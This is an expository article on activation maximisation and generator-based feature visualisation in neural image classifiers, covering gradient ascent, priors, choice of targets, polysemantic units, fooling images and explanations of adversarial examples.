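# Activation maximisation and generator-based probing of what neural networks have learned

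## What activation maximisation is

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A program searches for an input that makes the part respond as strongly as possible, and people then inspect the result. Most work on the method concerns networks that process images.

CaffeNet is a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One of its outputs is a score for "candle", which rises when the network is given a photograph of a candle. Activation maximisation is the search for the image that would raise such a score the most. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses the candle score as its worked example. If the image found this way showed a flame with no wax under it, that would suggest that the flame drives the score. An image full of birthday cake would suggest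 that the network has learned something about where candles usually stand.

### Units, layers and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers. CaffeNet's input is 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers, which pass through eight layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, using weights, which are multipliers set during training. The first five layers are convolutional, which means that a small filter slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. In the last three layers, every number depends on all the numbers in the layer before. CaffeNet is a close copy of AlexNet, which has about 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights and other parameters, according to *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and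 colleagues, 2018).

A *unit* is one number that a network computes, inside or at its output: a single neuron, the average of a channel, a class score. Its *activation* is the value it takes for a given input. The raw class scores of the last layer are *logits*, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

The candle probability therefore depends on the other 999 logits as well as on the candle logit.

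An *embedding* is the full list of numbers that represents an input at a given layer of a network. CaffeNet's sixth layer, for example, produces an embedding of 4,096 numbers. CLIP, a family of models, places images and texts in one embedding space so that matching pairs lie close together. Because it compares embeddings, it needs no fixed list of classes. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active parts. Each part is called an SAE feature and also counts as a unit.

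The search runs on gradients. For any pixel one can ask how much the candle logit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient is the list of answers for all 154,587 input numbers, and a procedure named backpropagation computes the entire list in one backward pass through the network. With that in hand the problem is short to state:

x* = argmax_x a(x)

Here x is an image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and the weights stay fixed. The usual procedure starts from random pixels, computes the gradient, takes a small step of size η along it, and repeats until the activation stops rising or the steps run out:

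x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

This finds a local peak, with no guarantee that a higher one does not exist elsewhere.

Training a network also follows a gradient, but it keeps the images fixed and changes the weights w at each step to reduce an error C on those images: w ← w − η · ∂C/∂w. Training uses many images and produces a changed network, whereas activation maximisation produces one new image and leaves the *probed network*, the one under study, unchanged.

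The *target* of the search can be a single unit, several units together, a direction in an embedding, or a complete embedding. When the target is a complete embedding, the search is for an image whose embedding is close to it, and this is called embedding inversion. The *match* is how close the finished image comes to the target, which can be measured by feeding the image back into the probed network. *Feature visualisation* is the use of such images to explain what a unit responds to.

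### From digits to ImageNet

The method got its name in a technical report of June 2009. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began with the obvious alternative, which is to look up the training images that activate a unit most. Somebody must then decide how many of these to keep and work out what they have in common, and perhaps only a part of each image matters. Since nothing obliges the search to stay inside the dataset, they let it range over all inputs of a fixed norm ρ (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values):

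x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Without the constraint, a first-layer unit would have no best input. Its value before any further processing is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant, and doubling every pixel value doubles w·x. With the norm fixed at ρ, the best input is ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's own weights displayed as a picture. Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent for them.

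Erhan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to two kinds of network, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and 12-by-12 patches of natural photographs. They started from nine random images per unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. When they showed each finished pattern to the network, most patterns mainly activated the unit they were generated for. Some third-layer patterns resembled distorted digits, and others resembled corners. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. They doubted that one simple picture could still sum up a unit as images grew larger, though they had hopes for convolutional networks.

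Four years later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried it on a convolutional classifier for ordinary photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a large collection with a class label for each picture. Labels bring a convenience that the 2009 networks lacked: every output unit has a name from the start, so nobody has to discover afterwards which one stands for dogs. They maximised

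S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit of class c for image I, and the second term holds the pixel values down. The pictures were recognisable, if odd, with several aspects of a class's appearance crowded into one frame.

### The preferred stimulus

Neuroscientists had been doing the same search by hand for half a century. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from cells in a cat's visual cortex, which stayed silent when they projected spots of light. After several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into the instrument and the cell, Hubel recalled, "went off like a machine gun" (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research). Such cells were found to respond to edges and bars of light at particular angles. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) reported the failures to get a response as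 well as the successes. Neuroscientists call an image that strongly excites a cell its preferred stimulus. For a long time they found such images through intuition, earlier studies and luck, according to Xiao and Kreiman (2020) in *XDream*. Xiao and Kreiman's own method uses an algorithm to propose images and scores them by the firing of a monkey's neuron.

Neuroscience has in turn borrowed activation maximisation from machine learning. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network as a model of the monkey visual system, synthesised images with it, and pushed the activity of sites in the cortical area V4 beyond naturally occurring levels. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) extends this to people. Images that a model predicted would excite a given region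 of visual cortex did excite it when people were tested in a brain scanner. This is a harder test than most synthesised images face, because an image made with one system has to work on another.

The human "Halle Berry neuron" responds to photographs of the actress's face, pictures of her in costume and her printed name, a range that no single picture would have revealed. Similarly, a single image may not show everything an artificial neuron responds to.

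### Dataset images, attribution and the lawn mower

The common practice is still to look up the dataset images that activate a unit most. The images are natural, and the method needs no tuning, but it can leave unclear which part of an image the unit responds to. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, and either the mower or the grass could be causing the activation. More photographs from the same collection help little if nearly every mower in it is on a lawn.

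A search that starts from random pixels should add grass only if grass raises the activation. So when the synthesised image for the lawn mower unit contains grass, as theirs did, we can be more confident that the unit responds to that context. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, makes the general point that this method separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely correlate with those causes.

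In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) searched for images that would make a captioning network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still reported a bird. The top-ranked photographs for this caption would probably not have revealed the problem, because they would have contained birds.

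Dataset images can in turn help correct the interpretation of synthesised ones. In *Feature Visualization*, a search for one unit produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which seemed to show the top of a dog's head. Further searches, with an added term that made the results differ from one another, produced images without eyes, which suggested that fur texture was a better description. The dataset supported this, as the photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. A dataset also contains images at every level of activation, whereas a single search produces an image at only one extreme.

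The lower end of that range is informative. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave a language model various kinds of evidence about an SAE feature and asked it which of two new images would activate the feature more, so guessing would score 50%. For bird photographs and the vision model DINOv3, the language model was 66.3% accurate with only the most activating images. Adding images with low activation raised this to 73.0%, and adding reconstructions, which show how an image changes when the feature is turned up or down, raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, where categories are coarser, adding reconstructions lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. The lawn mower problem therefore persists, and it seems to be worst where several fine visual properties share the same patch of an image.

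Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used network models of monkey neurons to find the images that excited each neuron most and least. They did this both by synthesising images with gradients and by ranking 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Many neurons had one feature that excited them and a different one that suppressed them, and a search for only the most exciting images would have missed the suppressing feature.

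*Attribution* takes a given image and marks the parts that mattered for the network's response. Simonyan and colleagues introduced a version of it in the same 2013 paper, using the same gradient. They computed the gradient of the class score once, at a real photograph, and displayed its size at each pixel instead of using it to change the image. The bright areas of this saliency map are the pixels where a small change would move the score most, and they tend to lie on the object. For the mower photograph, such a map could show whether the score is sensitive to the lawn in that picture, but not what the unit would respond to in pictures nobody has taken.

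### Priors and generators

The argument about grass assumed that the search could produce any image. In practice, an unrestricted search over pixels usually ends in an *adversarial pattern*, an input that strongly changes the network's response but has no corresponding meaning for people. It typically looks like noise, full of *high-frequency patterns* (content that changes sharply from one pixel to the next). Practitioners therefore add a *prior*, which is anything that makes the search more likely to produce some images than others. The simplest kind is a penalty R(x) that grows as the image becomes less natural by some hand-written measure, so that the search maximises a(x) − R(x). The fixed norm used in 2009 and the λ‖I‖² term used in 2013 were already weak priors.

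A much stronger prior is a *generator*, a trained network that turns a code, a prompt or noise into a realistic image. The search then leaves the pixels alone and changes the generator's input, the *latent code* h:

h* = argmax_h a(G(h))

G(h) is the image the generator makes from h, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues produced their images of candles and lawn mowers this way in 2016. Many current generators are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps. *DEXTER* (2025) uses one, Stable Diffusion, to produce images that activate a classifier's units.

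Without a prior, the search produces noise. With a very strong one, it comes close to looking pictures up in the generator's training data, which brings back the lawn mower problem. A generator that has seen mowers mostly on lawns may add the grass itself, so grass in the picture is weaker evidence that the unit responds to grass. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this trade-off as two requirements for a set of images: they should activate the unit strongly on average, and they should stay close to the distribution of natural images. Emphasising the first leads towards noise, while emphasising the second leads towards generic pictures that have little to do with the unit. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, a study of models of the human visual cortex, leaves the search unconstrained on the grounds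 that images with naturalistic constraints may not be faithful to the model.

The generator can strongly affect what the resulting image looks like. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used responses from the same recording site in monkey visual cortex to guide two generators, one that makes textures and one that makes photograph-like pictures of objects. The first search produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of images activated the site about equally strongly, and their common feature was a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second picture. A researcher who had run only the second search could reasonably have concluded that the site detects birds.

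An image can activate a unit strongly without being recognisable. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which probes a model of brain responses, the clearest face for a face-selective region came from a run that had not reached the highest activation. Every such image depends on the probed network, the prior and the path the search took, so it can be unclear whether the image describes the network or the search.

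## Choosing what to maximise

The choice of target partly determines what the final image shows. For example, maximising the logit for the class "candle" usually produces a different image from maximising its probability, even with the same network and search method.

### From one neuron to a whole layer

When an image x goes through the network, a convolutional layer computes a block of numbers A, where A[u, v, c] is the number at row u and column v of channel c. *Feature Visualization* lists five targets, from a single entry of A to a class probability. In the table below, H and W are the height and width of a channel, a_k is the logit of class k, and p_k is its probability after softmax.

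| Target | Quantity to maximise | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | A[u, v, c] | Which pattern at this position activates the filter? |
| A channel | (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} A[u, v, c] | Which pattern activates the filter across the image? |
| A layer (DeepDream) | Σ_{u,v,c} A[u, v, c]² | What does the layer as a whole respond to strongly? |
| A class logit | a_k | What counts as evidence for class k? |
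| A class probability | p_k | What makes class k win against all the others? |

All neurons in a channel share one filter, but each neuron depends only on a patch of the image, so its gradient is zero for every pixel outside that patch. Maximising the channel average rewards the pattern wherever it occurs, and the image tends to fill up with copies of it. Maximising the largest value in the channel instead would reward a single strong copy. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) allows either the average or the maximum, depending on the purpose of the analysis.

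The layer target comes from DeepDream, a technique Google introduced in 2015. It squares each activation A, and the gradient of A² is 2A · ∂A/∂x, so a unit with an activation of 10 has ten times the weight of a unit with an activation of 1. The search therefore amplifies whatever the layer already detects in the starting image, and the result depends heavily on that image. This target is useful for getting an impression of a layer but poorly suited to learning about any one unit in it.

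### Logits and probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues maximised logits rather than probabilities because a search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others, a reason that later work has repeated. If a classifier has two classes, each with a logit of 5, the probability of the first class is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁵) = 0.5. Lowering only the second logit to 0 raises that probability to e⁵/(e⁵ + 1) = 0.993, although the evidence for the first class has not changed. Raising the first logit to 10 instead would have the same effect, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. A search on the probability can therefore raise it by removing whatever suggests a rival class, without making the image look any more like the target class. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising probabilities, but the pictures were not visually prominent.

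There is a competing explanation, which *Feature Visualization* raises: softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. In the two-class case the derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at the start and 0.007 once p reaches 0.993, so the search slows almost to a halt. With 1,000 classes and equal logits it starts slowly as well, because p is 0.001 and the derivative is about 0.001. The usual remedy is to maximise the logarithm of the probability,

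log p_k = a_k − log Σ_j exp(a_j)

which has its peak in the same place but a derivative of 1 − p_k, or 0.999 at that slow start. *Feature Visualization* found this no better than using raw probabilities. That counts against the second explanation, though only weakly, as it is a remark about experience and the derivative of the logarithm also shrinks when p approaches 1. The article adds that a very strong prior makes the problem go away, whatever its cause, and that probabilities then become a principled target.

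Logits have their own drawback, because an image with a high logit for one class can have an even higher logit for another. Bykov and colleagues ranked the ImageNet validation photographs by ResNet-18's "Siberian husky" logit. The top photograph belonged to the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs. Snowy backgrounds also seemed to raise the score. Synthesised images can also score higher for a class other than the target. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) made images to maximise CaffeNet's "grocery store" logit. For some of them, the network's top class was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second.

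So the better target depends on the question. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes a way to map which parts of a given photograph influence the network's output. Its maps for different dog breeds look very similar when the target is the logit and rather different when it is the probability. The logit is therefore better for studying what the network has learned about dogs, and the probability is better suited to studying what separates one breed from another.

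### A unit for cats, foxes and cars

Unlike class outputs, hidden units have no names, and a single unit may respond to more than one thing. The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also known as InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* produced several deliberately different images for this unit, showing cats, foxes and car bodies.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that the unit responds to cats and cars as separate things, not to some subtle visual property they share. Their evidence is that the synthesised images contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They call such a neuron polysemantic, and suspect that it results from *superposition*, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons so that it can hold more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of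 n dimensions, though it has only n mutually perpendicular directions, has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

An image showing only a cat would hide the fact that unit 55 also responds to cars. Conversely, a unit that represents one concept can be mistaken for a mixture. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in CaffeNet's sixth layer whose images seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so the unit may represent a single concept, "something underwater". They applied two attribution methods to find out whether such units are true mixtures, but neither settled the question.

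### Are neurons better targets than random directions?

If a feature is spread over many neurons, the natural target is a weighted sum of their activations:

v · a(x) = Σ_i v_i a_i(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations in a layer and v is a list of weights that defines a direction in the space of activations. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The evidence is mixed on whether to prefer single neurons to other directions.

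Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked random directions v in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, and found the held-out images whose activations a(x) had the highest dot product v · a(x). They judged by eye, without a score, that the images for one random direction had as much in common as the images for one neuron. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

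*Network Dissection* (2017) uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and so on. It counts a unit as a detector for a concept if the area shared by the outlined region and the region where the unit is highly active is more than 4% of their combined area. One experiment applied a random rotation to the space of the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation removed no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly.

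These results conflict less than they seem to, because photographs that strongly activate a random direction can look alike even if the direction matches no labelled concept, or matches one that fifty other directions also match. *Feature Visualization* reports experience consistent with both results: random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

The likely reason for the neurons' advantage is the activation function, a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero, which most networks apply to each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that this singles out the neuron directions and encourages features to line up with them, but doesn't guarantee that they will. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the idea with activation functions that single out other directions, and the activations clustered around those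 directions instead. The activation function can't be the full explanation, though. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on ConvNeXt and inside the blocks of ResNet-50, two later convolutional networks, and found that the share of interpretable units tended to rise as they were rotated further from the neuron directions.

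A random direction is also a weak baseline. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) looks for good directions with algorithms that find regularities in a layer's activations, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that linear combinations of neurons capture coherent features better than single units on average. A researcher who can find a good direction v is probably better off maximising it than a single neuron.

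### Finding a direction

The simplest way to build a direction is to add neurons together. In *Feature Visualization*, maximising the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. Class logits can be added in the same way. But this method doesn't show which of the many possible combinations matter.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses real photographs to choose which combinations of neurons to maximise. It collects one list of activations from each of a million ImageNet images, arranges the lists on a flat map with similar ones close together, divides the map into cells, and makes an image from the average of each cell. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, sand and water occupy separate cells, and both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, one cell combines them. The map can only contain combinations that occur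 in the chosen photographs.

When the objective is a direction v, the dot product v · a(x) grows when activations grow in general, even if most of the growth has nothing to do with v. Suppose v = (1, 0). An image with activations (4, 6) scores 4, while an image whose activations (3, 0) point exactly along v scores only 3. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths and reverses the order, giving scores of 0.55 and 1. But it ignores the size of the activations, so (0.01, 0) would also score 1. The atlas multiplies the two measures, using (v · a) · cosⁿ, where a larger n puts more emphasis on the angle. With n = 1, the first two images score 2.2 and 3.

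### Concept vectors

One may also start from a word, such as "car", and look for the direction that goes with it. The usual method is to collect images with and without cars, record their activations at some layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form the *concept vector*. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, with 50 images on each side, and then visualised the vectors by maximising the cosine:

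x* = argmax_x (a(x) · v) / ‖a(x)‖, with ‖v‖ = 1

The image for "car" contained vegetation and road. To see how much of the vector represented cars, the researchers trained a second classifier whose positive examples were images without a car that the first had mistaken for car images. Across all the concepts, classifiers trained this way detected an object they had never been shown with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original classifiers. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. When the researchers subtracted the shared component from the car vector, the road and vegetation became much fainter.

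They compared this method with one that uses outlines of the objects. At each position in the layer, the activations multiplied by the vector's weights add up to a local score, and training pushes that score up inside the outline and down outside it. Images for the resulting vectors had less water around the boats, less road around the cars and less grass around the horses. The measurements agree with the pictures, up to a point:

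| Concept vector from | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in both accuracy columns. The outline method is better at finding the object itself, but its 59% accuracy is close to chance, and most of its evidence still comes from outside the outline. It also tends towards textures, such as shiny metal for cars, and does not work for concepts without a location. Using one weight per channel at all positions raised its two accuracies to 72.8% and 60.7%.

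A road in the "car" image can accurately reflect the vector, in which case the mistake is in the label someone gave the vector. The road does not show that the network confuses cars with roads.

### SAE features

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. To visualise one of its features, the search runs the image through the probed network, passes the activations to the autoencoder, and backpropagates the chosen feature's gradient through both. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this for the feature most associated with golf balls in a ResNet-18. The image went from noise to vague circles to objects with the texture of a golf ball.

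Whether SAE features make better targets than neurons seems to depend on the network. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) wanted to generate an image showing what had led a classifier to its decision about a photograph. They found the six units that contributed most to the decision, maximised the sum of their activations, and checked whether the classifier assigned the new image to the same class. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches instead of applying sliding filters throughout, it did so 11% of the time with neurons and 99% with SAE features. For ResNet-50, neurons did better, at 92% against 83% for SAE features. Yamauchi and colleagues think transformers mix their features more thoroughly, which leaves more for the autoencoder to separate.

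*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that superposition affects some models more than others, so comparing networks by their neurons can hide real differences between them.

### Several images for one target

Even a well-chosen target can have many different images that activate it, and restarting from new random pixels often leads back to the same one. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimising several images together and adding a term that rewards differences. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

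G[i, j] = Σ_{u,v} A[u, v, i] · A[u, v, j]

The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of all pairs of images:

C = − Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} cos(G_m, G_n)

The search maximises the activations and C jointly. For one unit, this produced several kinds of ball, whereas an ordinary search had produced a single image. Because the matrix sums over positions, it captures differences in texture and colour but hardly any in layout. Rewarding difference can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. It can also divide the subject unnaturally, because nothing in the term ensures that, for example, one image shows a football and another a tennis ball.

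Nguyen and colleagues kept the same target but changed the image from which the search starts. For a class such as "bell pepper", their method computes the embedding of each of the roughly 1,300 training images at CaffeNet's seventh layer, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and groups them into ten clusters. For each cluster, it averages the 15 images nearest the centre and starts the search from that blurry average. The results for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, a group of red ones, and green peppers on the plant. "Movie theater" produced rows of seats and the building's front by day and by night. Hidden units have no class, so for each unit the method clusters the 1,000 validation images that activate it most.

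The colours and general layout of these images come partly from the averaged photographs, not from the unit. The search can also leave its starting point altogether. It produced a whole pepper from a cluster of stuffed peppers, perhaps because the network does not respond to stuffing, or perhaps because whole peppers are so common in training that the search drifts towards them. For one hidden unit, searches that started from a photocopier and a truck both produced a yellow dog. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten by hand, so it does not show how many kinds of image a unit responds to.

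## Gradient ascent on pixels and why it produces noise

With a target chosen, the plain search needs only a start image and a loop. It runs as follows:

1. Start with an image x of random pixels, or of uniform grey plus a little noise.
2. Run x through the probed network (the forward pass) and record the activation a(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∂a(x)/∂x by backpropagation.
4. Multiply the gradient by the learning rate η and add it to x. If a pixel value has left the valid range, move it back to the nearest valid value.
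5. Stop if a(x) has reached a chosen level or the steps have run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

### Learning rate, starting point and local maxima

The learning rate η matters because a gradient describes only how the activation changes near the current image. Suppose the image is a single number x and the activation is −(x − 3)², which peaks at x = 3. Each step multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth per step. With η = 1, a search that starts at 0 jumps between 0 and 6 forever, and with η = 1.1 it moves further from the peak at each step. Real networks have no such simple formula, so practitioners find a workable rate by trial and error.

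Researchers also have to decide when to stop the ascent. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran 1,000 steps for every image in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Others stop once the network's confidence in the target class reaches a threshold. Neither rule depends on whether the picture has become recognisable.

The activation has many local peaks, and the start image determines which one the search climbs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from the average ImageNet image plus very faint noise and applied a mild penalty on pixel values. Different noise produced different images of the same class. If the start image is a photograph, the search may need to change it only slightly. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues mentions a slightly altered picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich". Such a picture is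 called an *adversarial example* and is produced by the same gradient ascent.

### Noise, then fragments

The survey also shows the result of a search from a random start for an image that activates CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit. The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, but people see only dense, sharp-edged noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, tuning the learning rate doesn't remove the noise. Long runs tend to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates.

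Even when the search produces noise, it usually reaches a very high activation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, ran a similar search on units inside Stable Diffusion, changing the model's compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. Without a suitable start image, every search in their trials collapsed into high-frequency noise. Even with one, a unit whose activation normally lies between 3 and 5 reached 14.3 on a muddle of fur and animal parts. They call such results adversarial maxima. But an activation far above the normal range doesn't prove that the search failed. One SAE feature reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and its images consistently showed diagonal strokes, matching the diagonal composition of the dataset images that activated it.

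Weak priors reduce the noise, and repeated fragments become visible. Several of the older methods in the survey produce pieces of bell pepper scattered over the image but no whole pepper. It is unclear from the images alone whether the network has learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin, or whether the fragments come from the search. The search could produce them because changing pixels separately makes it easier to add another patch of skin than to arrange all the patches into one pepper.

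### Fooling images

The 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues made these results widely known. They had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. They probed a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They made most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It changes an image at random and keeps the new version if the network's confidence in some class (its softmax probability) is higher than the previous best for that class.

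They ran the algorithm in two forms. One changed pixels independently. The other evolved a small formula-like network that computes a colour from each pixel's position, which favours symmetry and repetition. For LeNet, both forms reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, on images that look nothing like digits. ImageNet was harder:

| Images given to the ImageNet network | Median confidence |
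|---|---|
| Validation photographs, all | 60.3% |
| Validation photographs, correctly classified | 86.7% |
| Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 generations | 21.6% |
| Evolved as regular patterns, 5,000 generations | 88.1% |

Pixel-by-pixel evolution reached at least 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Gradient ascent on class probabilities did better, reaching 99.99% confidence, but the images it produced were mostly unrecognisable.

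Many of the regular patterns make some sense once one knows the label. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this happens because a classifier only has to learn how to separate the classes. The region of image space that it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside that region can score highly without resembling any of those photographs. When they removed some of the repeated elements by hand, confidence fell slightly in many cases, so the extra copies had been adding to the score.

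These patterns were only partly specific to a single network. After retraining from a different random start, the ImageNet network gave 64% of the images the same top label as before, but only about 6% of the images received that shared label with at least 99% confidence both times. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, the top label carried over for about a fifth of the images. That is far above chance with 1,000 classes, but most of the images depended on features more specific to the network they were made for.

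Training against the images only partly helped. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of them to ImageNet as an extra class, and the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network may have learned mostly to recognise the drawing style, because it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra class. For the digit network, 15 rounds of retraining did not stop new fooling images from appearing.

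Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, thought such an elaborate search procedure unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. Their digit classifier gave some digit a probability above one half for 98% of images of pure random noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adding a single gradient step to random noise produced the class they wanted 75% of the time on average. They concluded that the geometric structure in the evolved images came from the search procedure and was not needed to fool a network. The stitching on the baseball is therefore evidence about the network only to the extent that the drawing method was not biased towards producing it.

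### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation. Take a unit that computes a plain weighted sum w·x of n input numbers, and allow each input to change by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. If m is the average size of a weight, the activation rises by

ε · m · n

The limit ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the rise grows with n.

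Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values in an image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record is 1/255. Changing every value by one such step, in the direction that increases the activation, raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If pixel values vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25, the activation has a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.97, so this invisible change moves the activation by about six standard deviations.

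The size of the effect depends on moving each pixel in the right direction, which the gradient supplies. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical effect would be √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. If the signs of the weights follow no visible order, the added pattern looks like noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern they added was the signs of the classifier's weights, and people could not readily see how it related to 3s and 7s.

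The 150,528-input unit is simplified in that its weights all have the same size and its pixels are independent. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If every weight were positive and all pixels brightened and darkened together, the standard deviation would be 376 instead of 0.97, and a rise of 5.9 would be negligible. If the weights switched sign from one pixel to the next, neighbouring pixels in a photograph would largely cancel each other and the standard deviation would be smaller than 0.97. A small change therefore stands out most from natural variation when it follows a fine, alternating pattern.

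The toy example is also linear, unlike deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's response changes slope along a line through the input space, and found more changes in an adversarial direction than in a random one. This contradicts the assumption that the network is roughly linear around a photograph. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that even linear classifiers don't always have adversarial examples. The toy example shows that many tiny effects can add up to a large one, but a deep network may produce a large effect in another way.

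One possible explanation is superposition, which makes the directions of different features overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that small effects add up across features rather than pixels. Suppose the target feature overlaps slightly with 500 others, by 0.02 each. An input that activates each of those by 0.5 raises the target by 500 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 5, although the target's own pattern is absent. The 500 features need not have anything else in common, which would explain why the picture looks like unstructured noise. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so this interference stays small. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce.

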